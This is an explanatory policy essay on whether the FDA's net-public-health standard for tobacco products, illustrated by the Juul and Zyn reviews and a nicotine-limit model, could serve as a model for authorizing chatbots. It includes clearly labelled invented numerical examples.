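# Authorizing Chatbots by Their Net Effect on Public Health: The Tobacco Standard as a Model

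## Background: how tobacco products and chatbots reach the market

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product, such as an e-cigarette, first needs an authorization order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also reviews medicines. To get one, the company files a premarket application, a collection of studies on the product and the people likely to use it. The FDA then decides whether sale of the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test known as the public health standard. Unusually, the agency weighs the effect on non-users as well as users, where non-users are people who use no similar product today but might start because the new one is on sale.

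Chatbots reach the public without any such authorization. Companies test them largely as they see fit and put them online. More than a billion people now use them, and families and state governments are suing over deaths and other harms. Could a regulator use the tobacco method, adding up good and harm across the whole population, to decide which chatbots may go on sale? What would the makers have to show?

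### Why cigarettes needed a different test

The FDA's older test requires a drug or medical device to be safe and effective for its intended use. It has never required a product to be harmless. Many cancer drugs are poisonous, but doctors prescribe them because the benefit to the patient outweighs the damage. A product fails the test if it can injure people and has no treatment benefit to make up for it.

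In 1996 the FDA tried to bring cigarettes under this law, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. It issued rules that banned sales to anyone under 18 and limited vending machines and advertising. Tobacco companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

The Court's reasoning explains most of what came later. The FDA had documented that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. But the law on medical devices forbids the sale of a device that is dangerous to health when used as the label suggests, and it requires directions good enough to protect the user. No directions could make a cigarette safe. So if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to take them off the market and could not settle for keeping them away from children. But Congress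 had passed several laws on tobacco that assumed its continued sale. The Court concluded that Congress could not have meant the FDA to have this power, so stronger evidence of harm weakened the agency's claim to regulate.

Nine years later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), which gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco and a new standard for regulating it. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in its report *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), called this standard "more appropriate for inherently dangerous tobacco products" than the medical one. About 43 million American adults smoked at the time, and Congress did not want to outlaw smoking. The Act bars the FDA from banning a whole class of products, such as cigarettes. Its stated purposes include allowing continued sale to adults, keeping tobacco from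 minors, helping smokers quit, and overseeing the industry's efforts to develop less harmful products.

Once a ban has been ruled out, asking whether a tobacco product is safe is no longer useful, because its effect on public health depends on who will take it up and what they would have done otherwise. A nicotine product much less toxic than a cigarette benefits smokers who move to it completely, which tobacco regulators call switching, but harms teenagers who would never have smoked and become dependent on nicotine. The only way to judge such a product is to estimate how many people it would help, how many it would harm, and by how much.

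Lindblom, a former director of policy at the FDA's tobacco center, argues in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"* (2020) that the standard concerns only the health of the population as a whole. On this reading, harm to one group, even to young people, counts only as part of the total and has no extra weight. Lindblom also points out that Congress did not define "appropriate" in the Act or say how large or how likely a gain must be.

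The 2009 Act provides that nothing in it shall "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry". Congress could still write a similar test for chatbots, but supporters would have to argue for it on its merits because they couldn't cite the Act as precedent.

### Three approaches to a risky product

*Safe-and-effective review* happens before sale, and the maker carries the burden of proof. The maker names an intended use, runs trials on people with the relevant condition, and shows that the benefit to them justifies the risk. The review mostly leaves out effects on people who will never take the drug. *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (Brookings, 2025) puts the length of the process at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device.

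Review by *net population effect* also happens before sale and again puts the burden on the maker, but it counts the effects on everyone. Net population effect is the total health gained by people a product helps, minus the health lost by people it harms, compared with a world without the product. The FDA describes its tobacco reviews as considering risks and benefits to "users and nonusers". A harmful product can pass if it draws enough people away from something worse, and a fairly mild one can fail if most of its customers would otherwise have used nothing.

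Under *liability after harm*, a company can sell a product without permission, and if the product hurts someone, that person or a state attorney general can sue. Whoever sues has the burden of proof, which in an injury case means showing that the maker failed in a legal duty and that the failure caused the injury. The court rules on that case without adding up the product's effects on everyone else.

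An antibiotic for sore throats illustrates the differences. If it reliably cured bacterial infections and had few side effects, it would pass safe-and-effective review. But if millions of people took it for minor complaints, resistant bacteria would spread, and some people who had never taken the drug would die of infections that were once curable. With enough of those deaths, the drug would fail a test of net population effect. Lawsuits would probably not address the problem either, since a patient could hardly trace a resistant infection to one company's pills.

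Liability now governs chatbots, and its record so far is limited. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties then settled, and Garcia permanently dropped the suit in October 2026, so no court tested the facts. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which traces the case through the court docket, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026.

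Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company on its "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and also cites weak revenue, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. The app will probably outlast the company. On December 2, the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million from a buyer that plans to keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, and a bankruptcy court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The app has been at the center of several suits over children, but after two years of litigation, nobody has established whether it did more harm than good.

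*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed within two days in October 2026 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. State attorneys general filed eight of them, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded safety claims. Families' suits against OpenAI were still pending in San Francisco on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). A verdict in one of these cases may change how companies build chatbots.

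*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) likens this wave of lawsuits to the litigation against cigarette makers. The tobacco history is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. The largest cigarette companies settled with the states in 1998. In the findings of the 2009 Act, the U.S. Congress included a federal judge's conclusion that the major companies then sharply raised their promotional spending in ways that encouraged young people to start smoking. Congress added review before sale after seeing the effects of the very large settlement alone for a decade.

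### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that sustains a simulated personal relationship with its user. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, contrasts it with a general assistant, whose job ends when it answers a question, while a companion keeps the same character and relationship from one session to the next. Character.AI and Replika are the familiar American examples, and Talkie and PolyBuzz also have large followings. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are sold for many tasks. People use them to write code or plan a renovation, and some also turn to them for company or emotional support.

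In practice, the distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companion apps depends on features that both now share. Memory gives conversations continuity by letting a chatbot bring up, for example, a user's argument with a sister the week before. Voice makes a conversation feel more like a phone call than a search. A persona, supplied by the company or described by the user, gives the user a particular character to talk to. A general-purpose chatbot with all three can do most of what a companion app does, and the remaining differences are largely marketing and default settings. In late 2025, Brookings listed ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI as products with companion features.

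Surveys show people using general-purpose products this way. Chen (2026), in *AI's Secret 31% Find Friends With These 5 Tools*, reports a September 2026 Elon University study finding that 27% of American adult internet users engage socially or emotionally with AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chen's article is a news summary of the study, and "socially or emotionally" could cover anything from joking to romance, so the figure is best read as a rough upper bound on companionship.

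The blurring also happens inside companion apps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Among the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. People who share their chats may not be typical, and some of these conversations were role-play, which is closer to writing fiction than to keeping up a friendship. Even so, people's stated reason for using a chatbot is a poor guide to how they use it.

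This matters because an authorization law has to specify which products it covers. A rule based on the maker's label would miss ChatGPT, while one based on actual use could cover nearly every chatbot on the market. State legislatures writing narrower rules for chatbots have already split on this question. Most cover only programs that sustain a relationship, but some cover any program that simulates human conversation.

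### How many people use them

The general-purpose products have far more users. OpenAI, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), reported on August 31 that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users worldwide. A Chinese trade release, 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), put all chatbot apps outside China at about 1.11 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026, up roughly 35% in a year. The two figures were counted differently, so the difference between them can't be used to estimate how many people use ChatGPT's rivals.

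Dedicated companion apps are less than a tenth the size. Talkie had over 30 million monthly users in July, according to the same release. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Many of those accounts may be dormant.

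Together with the Elon survey, these numbers suggest that most social use of chatbots happens outside companion apps. Roughly 250 million American adults are online, and 27% of them would be well over 60 million people, about three times the number of Character.AI's American accounts. Even if only half of those people used chatbots in ways that would concern a regulator, a test limited to companion apps would miss most of that use.

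### What a test would add

No US law requires a company to get a regulator's authorization before releasing an ordinary chatbot, but a chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for an illness can count as a medical device and need FDA review. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists companies' duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI and having a protocol for users who mention suicide. None of the listed duties requires an official to approve the product first.

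Brookings wants regulators to treat AI companions as a health matter, using the tools they use on harmful drugs and devices, including a ban on access for minors. The full medical test is hard to extend to general-purpose chatbots, though, because safe-and-effective review starts from an intended use. A product that people consult about tax forms, loneliness and chest pain has no single use to test in a trial. A test of net population effect doesn't require a single use, because it estimates how selling the product would affect people's health in total.

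That estimate would be hard to produce. A maker would have to predict who would start using the chatbot and how often it would harm them, especially those who are young or already unwell. It would also have to show who would get better, and by how much. All of these numbers depend on the comparator, the alternative against which a regulator measures the product. For an e-cigarette, the obvious comparator is the cigarette, which is among the most harmful legal consumer products. A person who talks to a chatbot at midnight might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web, used a different chatbot or gone to sleep, and the chatbot could be better for them than some of these alternatives and worse than others.

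## How the FDA applies the test to a tobacco product

The FDA has had to choose comparators and weigh harm against benefit for real tobacco products under section 910(c) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is about a page long. The section appears in the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products*. It covers products that were not on the American market on February 15, 2007, and later modifications of those that were. Makers of products close enough to an older one can take a shorter route, but hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States by that date, so in practice e-cigarettes need the full review.

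### What section 910(c) requires

The FDA must refuse an application if it finds "a lack of a showing" that the product meets the public health standard. The maker has the burden of proof, so a product stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it would do more good than harm. The FDA must also refuse a product with misleading labels, inadequate manufacturing controls or an unjustified departure from an official product standard. Where practical, it must tell the applicant how to fix the application, which may require more research.

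The U.S. Code requires the FDA to consider two effects when it weighs a product's risks and benefits across the population: whether the product makes existing tobacco users more or less likely to stop, and whether it makes non-users more or less likely to start. A product can raise either likelihood for some people and lower it for others. For example, a new e-cigarette might help some smokers quit cigarettes but lead others, who were about to give up nicotine entirely, to vape for years.

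The statute calls for "well-controlled investigations" when appropriate, and these may include clinical studies. The FDA can accept other valid scientific evidence that it considers sufficient.

Section 910(c) does not specify how large or certain the gain must be, or how many adult smokers must quit to make up for one teenager who starts. It also doesn't require a mathematical model of the population. The FDA interprets the standard as requiring a net benefit, and most of the method described below is the agency's own. A legislature that copied this wording for chatbots would leave its regulator to fill the same gaps.

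### What goes into an application

After receiving thousands of applications that varied widely in detail, the FDA (2021) issued a rule specifying what an application must contain. A maker must describe the product's physical makeup and report in full on investigations into its health risks, including how those risks compare with those of other tobacco products. The application must contain enough information for the agency to make every finding the statute requires.

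The 92-page memo on the e-cigarette brand Juul, FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), shows what this means in practice. Reviewers looked at:

- Toxicology, meaning which harmful chemicals reach the user, in what amounts, and what cancer risk they carry.
- Abuse liability, which is a product's capacity to keep people using it and make them dependent. Juul's researchers measured nicotine in the blood and asked participants how much they liked the product.
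- Perception studies, which ask people how harmful they think the product is and whether they intend to try it.
- Use studies, which follow smokers for weeks or months to see what they actually do.
- Likely users, including young people and others who use no tobacco.
- Marketing plans, including the steps a company will take to keep its advertising away from minors.

Chemists, toxicologists, physicians, epidemiologists and social scientists each review their part of the file. A technical project lead then combines their findings and recommends a decision, and a senior official signs it. Lynn Hull, an FDA scientist, was the project lead for Juul.

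Juul supplied little information about vulnerable groups other than young people, and the FDA's reviewers did not require more. They reasoned that the scientific literature contained too little evidence to conclude that the product would affect those groups differently. This gap in the review may be defensible for nicotine, but it would be much harder to defend for chatbots, whose worst alleged harms involve people already in distress.

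### The added-benefit test for flavors

A tobacco-flavored e-cigarette mainly has to compare well with cigarettes. For any other flavor, including menthol, the FDA also compares the product with tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes. The maker must show that its product helps adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one does, by getting more of them to switch completely or cut down substantially. This is the added-benefit test, which courts call the comparative-efficacy standard.

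The FDA treats flavored products differently because flavors attract young people more than adults. In the 2024 National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of middle and high school students, 87.6% of those who vaped used a flavored product, while 8.5% used tobacco flavor. An earlier national study found that 93.2% of young people who had ever vaped began with a flavored product, compared with 54.9% of adults aged 25 and over. Suppose a mango pod and a tobacco-flavored pod help equal numbers of smokers quit, but the mango pod attracts more teenagers. Adding the mango pod to the market would then make public health worse. It can pass only if its extra benefit to adults exceeds its extra harm to young people.

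The FDA judges the risk to youth from surveys of flavored e-cigarettes in general, because the pattern of youth use is consistent across products. It wants evidence of adult benefit for the particular product, because studies of whether flavors help smokers switch have had mixed results, and the agency thinks the effect also depends on how a device feels, tastes and delivers nicotine. A maker therefore starts with a known risk counted against its product and has to pay for research that might show a benefit large enough to outweigh it.

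The FDA considers randomized trials and longitudinal cohort studies the strongest evidence, and has no general preference between them. A randomized trial assigns smokers to different products by chance, which makes the groups comparable. A longitudinal cohort study follows people who chose their own product, which is closer to real life, but the groups may have differed from the start. The agency gives little weight to one-time surveys, since switching takes time and usually involves a period of both smoking and vaping. It gives even less to surveys of intentions, because they don't measure use.

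The FDA kept menthol e-cigarettes under the same test as fruit and candy flavors. Its reviewers had considered an easier path for menthol because menthol smokers prefer menthol e-cigarettes, which might have helped them quit, but the studies did not show that this preference led to more switching. A company also cannot avoid the test by promising careful advertising or age checks in shops. In the agency's experience, only a lock on the device, such as a fingerprint reader, might reduce the youth risk enough to lower the adult benefit required.

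The test is flawed because it compares only how often users of each flavor switch, while the total number who switch also depends on how many smokers try each flavor. If menthol attracted twice as many smokers as tobacco flavor but helped each of them no more, it could still produce far more switching, which a comparison of rates among users would not show.

### The sliding scale and its critics

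In March 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that would vary the test by flavor. The FDA's notice, *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications* (2026), describes a "risk-proportionate, product-specific approach" and identifies fruit, candy and dessert flavors as the greatest concern. Makers would have to show more benefit to adults for flavors that appeal more to young people. Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Flavored ENDS PMTAs* (2026) calls this a "sliding scale" and quotes the draft's examples of flavors that may appeal less to young people, including coffees, teas and spices. As issued, the draft was not binding on the FDA or anyone else.

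The FDA had already stated in the Juul memo, eight months earlier, that the burden of showing benefit increases with the known risks. But in that memo it used only two categories of flavor, tobacco and everything else. The draft would divide the second category, making it easier for some of the products in it to be authorized.

Senators Susan Collins and Richard Durbin, who sponsored the 2009 Act, think this is too lax. In a letter to the FDA's commissioner, Collins and Durbin (2026) predicted that the guidance would increase the number of flavored e-cigarettes on legal sale. They noted that 28% of high school students who vape reported using mint, one of the flavors the FDA seemed ready to treat as less risky. They also argued that a flavor's small share of a market full of illegal fruit and candy products does not show that young people would avoid it if those products disappeared. A coalition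 of health, medical and civil rights groups made a similar objection in a statement published by the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network. The groups wrote that young people's favorite flavors have changed a lot over time, often because of regulators' decisions.

The FDA's own evidence supports the critics here. In 2020 the agency began enforcing the law against flavored pods and cartridges but not against disposable e-cigarettes. The share of high school vapers who used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Hull cited this shift in the Juul memo to show how strongly flavors attract young people. The shift also means a scale based on last year's survey could be out of date soon after the FDA acts on it.

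The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that the burden is prohibitive. According to FDA's *Open Public Comment Period* (2026), a maker must still demonstrate the added benefit "via appropriate studies". Lowering the required benefit can make such studies more expensive, because small differences are harder to detect. To tell a switching rate of 45.5% from one of 40%, at the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 1,300 smokers for each flavor. If the difference is half as large, it needs about 5,000. A small company with a coffee-flavored product might therefore be no more able to meet the lower requirement than the higher one. Both complaints can be right, because the scale could let in more flavors that appeal to teenagers and still exclude every maker without a large research budget.

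### Juul's menthol e-cigarettes

Vaping among middle and high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, as flavored pods spread. Durbin (2025) and fellow senators said Juul had set off this epidemic. In July 2020 the company applied to sell its device with menthol and tobacco pods, each in two nicotine strengths. The application included more than 110 studies, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*. The FDA authorized the products on July 17, 2025.

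The toxicological case for Juul was strong. FDA reviewers calculated that each Juul product carried less than 5% of the lifetime cancer risk of a standard research cigarette. When smokers used only Juul for six days, markers of toxic chemicals in their blood and urine fell about as much as in smokers who stopped without switching. But the tobacco-flavored pods carried a cancer risk 41% to 55% above the median for e-cigarettes the FDA had already authorized, and two chemicals that leached into the liquid posed a risk of uncertain size. Hull accepted these risks because smokers would gain much more by switching from cigarettes than they might lose by choosing Juul over another e-cigarette.

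Juul's abuse liability counted both for and against it. Once people were used to the product, it was about as addictive as their usual cigarettes. This is partly an advantage for smokers, since a weak substitute would leave the craving in place. But Hull also concluded that people who had never used tobacco would probably progress to regular use if they started. No redesign could easily remove that risk while keeping the benefit to smokers.

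The evidence on switching came mainly from two studies. In the first, an online trial, the company's researchers randomly assigned smokers who had not vaped in the past month to one of three groups. One group received tobacco-flavored Juul, another could choose among eight flavors, and the third got only printed advice on quitting. After 12 months, 17.9% of those using the tobacco-flavored product reported not having smoked for 30 days. The trial could not show whether menthol did better, because nobody was randomly assigned to menthol and people in the second group could pick flavors that were not in the application.

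For menthol, the FDA therefore relied on the second study, a cohort of adults who had recently bought Juul. *Comparative risk perceptions of switching to JUUL vs. continued smoking*, a later analysis of the cohort, drew on 22,905 established smokers who had bought a starter kit in 2018. Researchers surveyed them up to six times in the first year, and the FDA reviewed two years of data. Over that period, menthol users were 11% to 15% more likely than tobacco-flavor users to have switched, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The figure depended on how analysts treated people who had stopped responding.

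The memo contains several other rates that help in judging these results.

| Group | Share who stopped smoking |
|---|---|
| Juul buyers using menthol, two-year cohort | 44.1–51.9% |
| Juul buyers using tobacco flavor, two-year cohort | 38.4–46.6% |
| Smokers using tobacco-flavored Juul, online trial | 17.9% |
| Smokers who vaped, national study, 2018–2021 | 30.9% |
| Smokers who did not vape, same national study | 20.0% |
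| Smokers using nicotine patches, gum and similar products | 8–9% |
| Smokers quitting without help | 5–6% |

These studies measured different people over different periods, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Hull stressed the contrast between the cohort's rates and the single-digit rates at the bottom. That contrast favors Juul because everyone in the cohort had just paid for an alternative to cigarettes, and many were probably trying to quit. In the randomized trial, the rate for the same flavor was less than half the cohort's. In the national study, the gap between smokers who vaped and those who did not was about 11 percentage points. That still suggests a benefit, and the cohort showed one even when analysts assumed that everyone who dropped out was still smoking. But the benefit is probably much smaller than a comparison of 45% with 5% implies.

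The comparison between menthol and tobacco flavor is somewhat more reliable, because both groups had bought Juul. Five or six more smokers per 100 switched with menthol than with tobacco flavor. However, these people chose their own flavor, and adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers measured. The advantage was also larger, at 22% to 28%, among people who smoked non-menthol cigarettes. If menthol pods worked by giving menthol smokers a familiar taste, one would expect the opposite.

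On youth risk, the 2024 survey found that 12.6% of students who vaped had used Juul in the past 30 days, and 3.2% named it as their usual brand. About 5.9% of all students vaped, so roughly 0.7% of all students had used Juul recently. But in the company's own survey, about half of the adolescents who had never used Juul were curious about it, and a third had some intention of trying it. Hull gave more weight to their low interest in the two flavors under review, but acknowledged that youth use could change depending on what other products were on the market.

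The FDA's epidemiologists called menthol's added benefit "moderately beneficial". Hull concluded that this benefit outweighed the added risk to young people, provided the company accepted limits on its marketing. The application contained no device lock, so the decision rested on the switching data. In the final balancing, Hull did not estimate how many additional teenagers would start because menthol was on sale, or how much health they would lose. The company had submitted a population model, which Hull judged informative but "likely overestimated".

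Stanton Glantz, a longtime tobacco researcher and critic of the industry, objected to the age of the evidence. Most of the memo's citations date from before 2020, as he pointed out in *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass* (Glantz, 2025). The criticism applies mainly to the adult evidence, since the youth survey was recent. People in the cohort bought Juul in 2018, when they had different alternatives. A smoker choosing a menthol pod in 2025 may behave differently, and the memo offers little basis for judging whether they would.

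### The Zyn decision

Six months before it authorized Juul, the FDA authorized 20 Zyn nicotine pouches, which users place between the gum and the lip. The FDA's review, *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), classed all 20 as having a flavor other than tobacco, but the agency did not require them to outperform a tobacco-flavored pouch.

Zyn's toxicology was better than Juul's. The laboratory tested for 42 harmful chemicals and found 36 at levels too low to measure. The evidence on behavior was more limited. In a 10-week study of adult tobacco users who took up Zyn, nearly a quarter had switched completely by the end. The rates ranged from 19.8% for one mint flavor to 34.8% for coffee, but the differences were not statistically significant. Results like these would probably have failed the added-benefit test.

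Low youth use made the difference. Only 1.8% of students used nicotine pouches of any brand in 2024, and the company's research found little interest among adults who did not use tobacco. The FDA said that young people's use of pouches had stayed low despite growing sales, and it warned that it could withdraw the authorization if their use rose notably. The FDA has since let the company advertise Zyn with a claim of reduced risk, in an order that HCPLive (2026) dates to June 30.

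One could read the two decisions as consistently applying a single rule, under which the FDA requires less proof of benefit to adults when the risk to young people is lower. The FDA wrote that low youth use "partially alleviated" its concern about Zyn's flavors, which National Law Review's *FDA Issues First Marketing Authorization* instead takes as a sign that the added-benefit test has no basis in the statute. The FDA also reasoned that a range of flavors would make users of cigarettes and moist snuff more interested in trying Zyn. It counted this as a benefit, although a comparison of switching rates leaves out the effect on how many people try a product.

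The youth figures also depend on which products the FDA counts. Roughly 0.7% of students used Juul, fewer than the 1.8% who used nicotine pouches. But the agency judged Juul's menthol pods partly by the poor record of flavored e-cigarettes as a class. If it had considered Juul alone, it could have called youth use low. Section 910(c) does not specify whether the relevant risk is the brand's or the category's.

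### How much depends on the agency's judgment

The FDA refused Juul's application in June 2022 and later authorized it under the same statute. According to the National Law Review, the refusal cited a lack of data on genetic damage and on chemicals leaching from the pods. The agency suspended the refusal within two weeks and rescinded it in 2024. Juul then supplied more information, which accounts for part of the change. The FDA had also revised its approach to toxicology in the meantime, as Hull acknowledges in a footnote to the memo. A company that planned its studies around the agency's methods in 2020 could not have known which methods would apply when the FDA made its decision.

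The missing weights matter even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose 100,000 smokers buy menthol pods instead of tobacco-flavored ones. By the cohort's figures, about 5,500 more of them would switch. If a teenager who starts vaping loses a tenth as much health as a smoker gains by switching, menthol remains worthwhile until it leads 55,000 more teenagers to start vaping. If the teenager loses half as much, the limit is 11,000. Toxicology can narrow the range, but someone still has to decide how to count decades of dependence that may never cause disease, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

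Under Lindblom's reading of the statute, harm to young people has no extra weight, so this would be a problem of measurement. Collins and Durbin wrote that they meant premarket review to keep out products likely to increase youth use, which suggests that they would accept a much lower limit. In the Juul memo, Hull wrote that preventing young people from starting was a "central priority", but did not say how many adults would have to switch to justify one more teenage user.

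## Adding up harms and benefits across a population

In the Juul memo, Hull weighed adult switching against teenage vaping without putting the two on a common scale. Healthy years of life can provide one, and the arithmetic is short:

*Net population effect = the sum, over all groups, of (people in the group × change in the probability of use × change in health per person)*

A group is a set of people who would have behaved alike if the product had never gone on sale. Smokers who would have kept smoking belong in a different group from smokers who were about to quit, because the same e-cigarette can help the first and harm the second. The change in probability counts only people who act differently because the product is available, so it can be much smaller than the share of the group who use the product.

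Even one e-cigarette can affect many groups of people. Lindblom, in *How Would an Ethically Responsible FDA Evaluate PMTA and MRTP Applications*, counts two kinds of gain, from smokers who switch and from young people who vape but would otherwise have smoked. The possible losses are more varied. Some smokers will both vape and smoke when they would otherwise have quit one or both, some vapers will take longer to stop, some former smokers will return to nicotine, and some people will start who would never have used it. Leaving any of these groups out of the sum amounts to assuming that the product has no effect on it.

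### An invented tobacco example

Suppose a new e-cigarette goes on sale in a country with 1,000,000 smokers and 4,000,000 young non-users. All of these numbers are invented.

- Because of the product, 2% more of the smokers switch, and each gains 5 healthy years: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 5 = +100,000.
- Another 1% of the young non-users start vaping, and each loses half a healthy year: 4,000,000 × 0.01 × −0.5 = −20,000.

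The net effect is a gain of 80,000 healthy years, so the product passes. Although 40,000 young people start using it and it helps only 20,000 smokers, each smoker gains ten times as many healthy years as each young person loses.

Suppose that 20% of those 40,000 starters go on to smoke cigarettes. *Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health*, by Yagi, Lushniak and Miller, reports that smokers live at least ten years less than non-smokers. If each of the 8,000 new smokers loses a further 10 healthy years, the total loss is 80,000 years and the net effect falls to zero. At 10%, the product would still produce a net gain of 40,000 healthy years, and at 30% it would produce a net loss of 40,000.

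So the answer depends mostly on a figure that nobody can observe until years after the product goes on sale. Even then it is hard to estimate, because it includes only people who would not have smoked without the product. A teenager who vapes at 15 and smokes at 20 might have smoked anyway.

### Following people year by year

The formula assumes each change happens once, but people quit, relapse, switch and die over decades. A simulation model can track these changes. It divides the population into states, such as never having smoked, smoking, having quit, and using a smokeless or vaping product. Each year it moves a share of the people in each state to another. For example, of 1,000 smokers aged 40, 50 might quit, 30 switch and 4 die, leaving 916 smokers at the start of the next year. Analysts run the model with and without the new policy or product, and the difference between the two runs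 is the estimated effect.

A recent example is FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, a January 2025 proposal to cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to create or sustain addiction. The limit would also cover most cigars and pipe tobacco, but not e-cigarettes. The 2009 Act applies the same public health standard to a rule like this, which covers a whole class of products, as it does to a decision on one company's application.

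The FDA started with the American population by age, sex and smoking status, and took rates of starting and quitting from national surveys. It estimated death rates by multiplying the rate for people who had never used tobacco by a relative risk, which is about 2.5 for smokers and 1.18 for people who use only products that do not burn. The extra risk is therefore 1.5 for cigarettes and 0.18 for those products, or 12% of the extra risk from cigarettes. E-cigarettes are too new for their lifetime death rates to be known, so the agency used the figure for smokeless tobacco.

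These are the main projections, assuming that the limit takes effect in 2027:

| Projected effect | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Additional people who stop smoking in the first year | 12.9 million | 0.8–24.8 million |
| Young people who never take up smoking, by 2100 | 47.6 million | 12.6–64.1 million |
| Tobacco deaths avoided by 2100 | 4.3 million | 1.6–4.6 million |
| Life years gained by 2100 | 76.4 million | 26.5–82.5 million |

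Only 2 million of the 76.4 million life years would be gained by 2040, because smoking usually kills people decades after they start.

The inputs about behavior are the weakest. The FDA had to predict how smokers would react if ordinary cigarettes could no longer be sold legally, so it asked eight outside experts in 2015 and seven of them again in 2018. Between 2015 and 2018, their median estimate of the share of smokers who would quit in the first year rose from 25% to 36%, and their median estimate of the fall in people starting to smoke rose from 46% to 63%. The agency then ran 1,000 simulations on each of the seven experts' answers. Two experts expected much less quitting than the others, which helps explain why the first-year range starts at 0.8 million.

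The FDA also estimated quitting from clinical trials of very-low-nicotine cigarettes. Based on those trials, it doubled the normal quit rates, which produced figures between 6.4% and 19.8%, far below the experts' median. The FDA points out that the resulting health gains stayed within the range it had already projected, but this is little reassurance because the experts disagreed so widely that the range would have included most plausible answers.

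Still, the projected benefit is large even at the pessimistic end of the range. Its size is very uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the policy would do more good than harm, because it would lead more people to quit and fewer to start, with little harm to offset those gains. An application for a single new product is harder to judge, since its sale usually helps some people and harms others.

One of the FDA's checks is especially relevant to chatbots because it shows that the model counts unmeasured harms as zero. The agency assumed that 20% more people who would never have used tobacco would take up vaping or another smokeless product. The gain in life years fell by less than 1%, from 76.4 million to 75.9 million. The gain in quality of life did not change, because the FDA had no data on how those products affect it. Millions of people could become dependent on nicotine without changing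 that total.

The FDA was already updating the expert estimates when it published the proposal, and it took comments until September 15, 2025. It does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn the rule. By law, such a standard normally takes effect at least a year after the FDA publishes the final rule, so a 2027 start now looks unlikely.

### An invented chatbot example

The same formula works for a chatbot with 10,000,000 users. These numbers are also invented, and each row includes only effects that would not have happened without the chatbot.

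| Effect | People | Healthy years each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of users benefit | 1,000,000 | +0.01 | +10,000 |
| 1 user in 100,000 dies | 100 | −50 | −5,000 |
| 2% of users become dependent | 200,000 | −0.02 | −4,000 |
| Net effect | | | +1,000 |

The chatbot passes narrowly. Doubling the deaths turns the result into a loss of 4,000 healthy years, and doubling the dependence turns it into a loss of 3,000. Much smaller errors would also make the result negative. It would be enough for the chatbot to cause 121 deaths instead of 100, or for the average benefit, which is less than four days of healthy life, to be a little over a tenth smaller.

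In the tobacco example, a smoker who switches gains five years, and a study of a few thousand people can detect extra switching. For the chatbot, a million very small gains have to outweigh a hundred very large losses, and both are hard to measure. A trial would need more than two million people in each group to reliably distinguish one death per 100,000 users from two. Some of the ten million users would have died by suicide even without the chatbot, and the regulator would have to separate those deaths from the additional ones.

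A simulation model would not solve this problem. It could move people each year between states such as non-user, occasional user and dependent user. But the FDA could use decades of surveys to set its starting rates for smoking, and chatbots have no comparable history.

When the estimate is this close to zero, the regulator also needs a rule for handling doubt. Lindblom suggests one for tobacco applications. The FDA would multiply the highest reasonable estimate of the chance of net harm by the largest reasonable size of that harm. It would then multiply the lowest reasonable chance of a net gain by the smallest reasonable size of that gain. It would authorize the product only if the first result were no more than a set fraction of the second.

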